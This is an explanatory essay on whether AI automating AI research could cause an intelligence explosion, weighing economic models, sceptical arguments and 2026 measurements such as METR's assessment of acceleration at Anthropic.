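Researchers don't know whether AI progress requires experiments on large models. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. This seems more useful than another estimate from the same historical data, though only a company with many chips could test the largest models.

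### Data and training time

Training data might also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028. A shortage may limit AI research less than other fields, because a system can change some code, run it and see whether the result is faster.

The largest training runs can take three months or more, which sets a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. Companies can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either method can go.

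### Efficiency and capability together

The equation with L = CA assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli considers the period before then, when some tasks still need people. In that period, an explosion requires quick gains in both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of computing power).

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once and then waits for people to do the rest. With unlimited computing power, total research output can still be no more than

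L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is zero and AI can do 90% of the tasks, output can rise at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold. So the last few human tasks may be a serious bottleneck or a minor one, depending on a number that economists mostly borrow from other parts of the economy.

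If capability alone improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them. The effective number of AI researchers doesn't grow, and since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for each condition separately, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The capability estimate combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

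Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on how widely Tadepalli chose to vary each input and on the model's simplifications, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the need for experiments, which could make an explosion seem more likely than it is. It also treats AI that is better than the best people at choosing research directions as merely more efficient, which could have the opposite effect.

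The most important unknown is how quickly efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli's main source suggests the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. But another study attributes most past gains to changes that work much better in larger models. Without those changes, efficiency grew by only about 9% a year. At that rate, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would have no chance of an explosion.

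### Thorstad's case for scepticism

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond ours. He thinks a claim of such growth is extraordinary and needs very strong evidence. Growth that looks explosive often levels off. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the curve became infinite in 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

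He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, drug companies developed more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they developed fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

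Thorstad cites Moore's law, under which the capacity of chips doubled about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to maintain this pace rose 18-fold. This is a problem for Bostrom's calculation, which treats the effort behind past progress as constant.

But it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over the same period. This implies an r of about 5, well above the threshold. As *From Grind to Grasp* points out, progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work, provided the available work grows faster. The figure of 5 is probably too high for automated research, because the effort in that study includes spending on equipment as well as people. Still, β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the question is whether λ is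 larger than β.

Thorstad is right that the evidence doesn't justify confidence. Estimates of r are indirect, and many of their ranges include values below 1. But he asks for evidence of sustained growth over several orders of magnitude. A tenfold acceleration lasting a year or two would require much less, and it could still put one company far ahead of the others.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He pointed out that science already improves itself. Scientists invent instruments, computers and methods that help other scientists, and their number has grown exponentially. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, because problems get harder and large groups are hard to coordinate. He also argued that most human ability lies in our civilisation, so an isolated brain can't design a better brain, and an isolated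 machine would have the same problem.

Yudkowsky argued in a reply the same year that science has improved scientists' tools but left their brains much the same. The history of science therefore doesn't test what would happen if each generation of researchers could make the next one more intelligent.

Jones's equation suggests another reply. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, A also grows at a steady rate, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whether r is 0.75 or 1.5. The two curves differ in shape only when A starts to determine the number of researchers, which it never has in human science. So if Chollet's linear progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it is compatible with an explosion after automation. If it is linear on an ordinary scale, returns to research are very low and he has a much stronger case. There is no agreed unit of scientific progress,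 so it is hard to say which scale is right.

The objection about isolated brains is strongest against a single program improving itself alone. AI systems at a large AI company could draw on its thousands of employees, its worldwide chip suppliers and its rivals' published research. They would also face some of the company's delays, so Chollet's point about coordination is still a reasonable basis for doubting how much a million extra researchers could add.

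### More efficient or more intelligent

Even if r is above 1, the result might not be a superintelligence. The equations mostly describe software that does the same work with less computing power. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's weak language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world.

Thorstad makes a related point about hardware. If computing power doubles every two years for fifty years, it grows about 33 million times, but it is hard to find a sense in which today's machines are 33 million times as intelligent. According to *Summary*, he concludes that intelligence has risen more and more slowly relative to hardware, so recalcitrance has been increasing. This objection would apply even if hardware had improved itself without human help.

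The answer depends partly on whether AI becomes more efficient to run or to train. Greater efficiency in running lets a company use more copies of the same AI, while greater efficiency in training lets it build a more capable AI with the same chips. Chan and colleagues say that researchers don't know how to convert one kind of gain into the other. They assume that a more capable model adds to the research workforce in proportion to the improvement in training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable. The true returns may be much higher if one brilliant AI can do what no number of ordinary ones could, or much lower if intelligence rises much more slowly than efficiency.

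Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before it reached its limits. The effective computing power behind AI training, which counts better software as well as more chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought equates this improvement with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. An explosion could bring superintelligence much sooner if steady progress would have produced it within that time. But it might leave AI bad at learning from experience if today's methods would still have had that weakness after 16 more years.

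## Measured effects of AI on AI research

The estimates of r in the previous section describe a future in which AI does all the research. AI already does some of it, so companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much it helps. Their figures measure four different things:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes without help
- how much faster researchers work with AI than without it
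- how much faster AI itself improves as a result

Only the last of these measures the loop directly, and it is the hardest to estimate.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 10 writing code and 30 choosing experiments, checking code and interpreting results. If an AI does 80% of the coding instantly, she can do the same work in 32 hours, so she is 1.25 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes her 4 extra hours, she needs 36 hours and is only 1.11 times as fast.

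AI progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If every researcher became 1.11 times as fast and computing power stayed the same, software would improve about 6% faster. AI could therefore write 80% of a company's code without changing the pace of progress much.

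The share of tasks that AI completes can be misleading in a similar way. If a week's work consists of nine one-hour tasks and one 31-hour task, an AI that finishes the nine short ones has completed 90% of the tasks but less than a quarter of the work.

Both examples assume the researcher does the same work as before. When code takes almost no time to write, she may also run analyses she would never have had time for, so the gain could be larger than the hours saved.

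### What the companies report

In its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, much like the extra hours of checking in the example.

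The Anthropic essay also describes a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. The test does not measure the harder task of deciding which results are worth looking for.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as code. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

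In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a small correction to a change of plan, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the work the AI did.

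The companies produced all these figures themselves. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors. But fast enough progress would trigger commitments under its safety policy, which gave it a reason to be cautious about claiming such progress.

### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

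Comments on Kwa's post show why the calculation is difficult. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers now use more code per project. This could mean better research, but one commenter thought a company might test more product ideas and find good ones about as often as before.

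Experiments can avoid some of these problems by comparing work done with and without AI. METR (2026) reports that in its trial with open-source developers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. In a later trial, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both groups include no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, but it considers the later trial's results unreliable because the true gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from that trial.

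Surveys give higher figures. In another study, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

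In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

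Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for claims like this. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should value its AI tools as much as having everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. A twelvefold gain would be even less likely to pass the test.

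### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of AI progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

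METR relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to measure progress. It compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report the following estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
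| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models.

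Outsiders could have missed the acceleration because they couldn't see the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Epoch's public index, which has risen fairly steadily since 2024, is therefore compatible with METR's result.

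METR could be overestimating the acceleration. AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at ordinary work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

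The study is hard for others to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

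### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR first looked for other causes. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not one of them. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

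This process can support the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, but not a figure as exact as 80%. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

Tadepalli thinks METR's figure is too high because it leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. By the formula above, doubling research labour alone would make software progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and computing power would make it twice as fast, so AI labour alone would account for 46% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below 50%.

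The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic gave researchers more chips because AI had made their time more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the gains from those chips too. But a software-only explosion would have to happen without extra chips, so Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for predicting one.

### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

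In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Zvi says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Six weeks later, METR published an estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, but this estimate includes causes other than AI, so it does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's report.

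If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.7. Both figures are below two, so METR's central estimate is compatible with the system card. However, METR's range also includes values that conflict with the card. If the pace had tripled, with AI again causing 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 2.6 times as fast. METR also had data from October, after Anthropic published the card.

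The disagreement is clearer over Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Progress must reach, or be expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research. The second condition doesn't require AI to have caused all of the doubling.

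Anthropic judged in August that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends partly on the earlier rate of progress, because if that rate was higher, the same recent progress would be less than a doubling.

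### Evidence from real research tasks

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion was not close. According to Noahpinion's summary, he claimed that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign of progress accelerating. METR's study has since weakened the last claim, at least for Anthropic.

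In November, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's benchmarks or the forecast scenario *AI 2027* would have predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR has also had trouble with its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities of public models as increasingly hard to measure.

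Naam and METR could both be right, because they used different data and measured different things. METR studied only Anthropic, while Naam used very little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable details. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so AI could help a great deal even if it couldn't finish a long project alone.

Kirgis and colleagues tested longer projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate how often AI fails at such work, and newer models might do better.

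Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects this weakness to be temporary. He expects AI to improve very quickly at AI research, as it did at mathematics, because in both fields it can check many of its answers and practise thousands of times. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person.

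The comparison with mathematics works best for tasks like making a program run faster, where a test gives a quick and definite answer. It is weaker for choosing which idea to spend a month testing. A researcher may not know whether the choice was good until a much larger model is trained, and working longer hours wouldn't shorten that experiment.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more research spending than the last. They conclude from their own economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

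As with Thorstad's figures for computer chips, progress could still accelerate while each improvement requires more research, if AI increases the amount of research even faster. Much of the available evidence also dates from before AI did a large share of the work. But if each improvement keeps requiring more research as AI takes over more of it, Garicano and Imas will have a much stronger case.

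### Whether the acceleration will continue

Even doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself lead to an intelligence explosion, because better AI would have to keep increasing the pace, for example from two times the original to four and then eight.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, also changed their minds after METR's study, and now all expect AI systems to become better researchers than the best humans in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Before the study, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

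That is a large change to base on one company and one year of acceleration. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though AI can speed up research a great deal without reaching that point.

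For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to improve first at coding and then at research, but they disagreed about how quickly this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

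The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had written about self-improving AI or related subjects, and only 25 accepted. People at AI companies may know more about recent progress, but they may also have joined because they already believed in it. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

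Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. One reason was competition, since a company that sells its best research system also helps its rivals. Another was the shortage of chips, since a chip that is serving customers can't run the company's own research at the same time.
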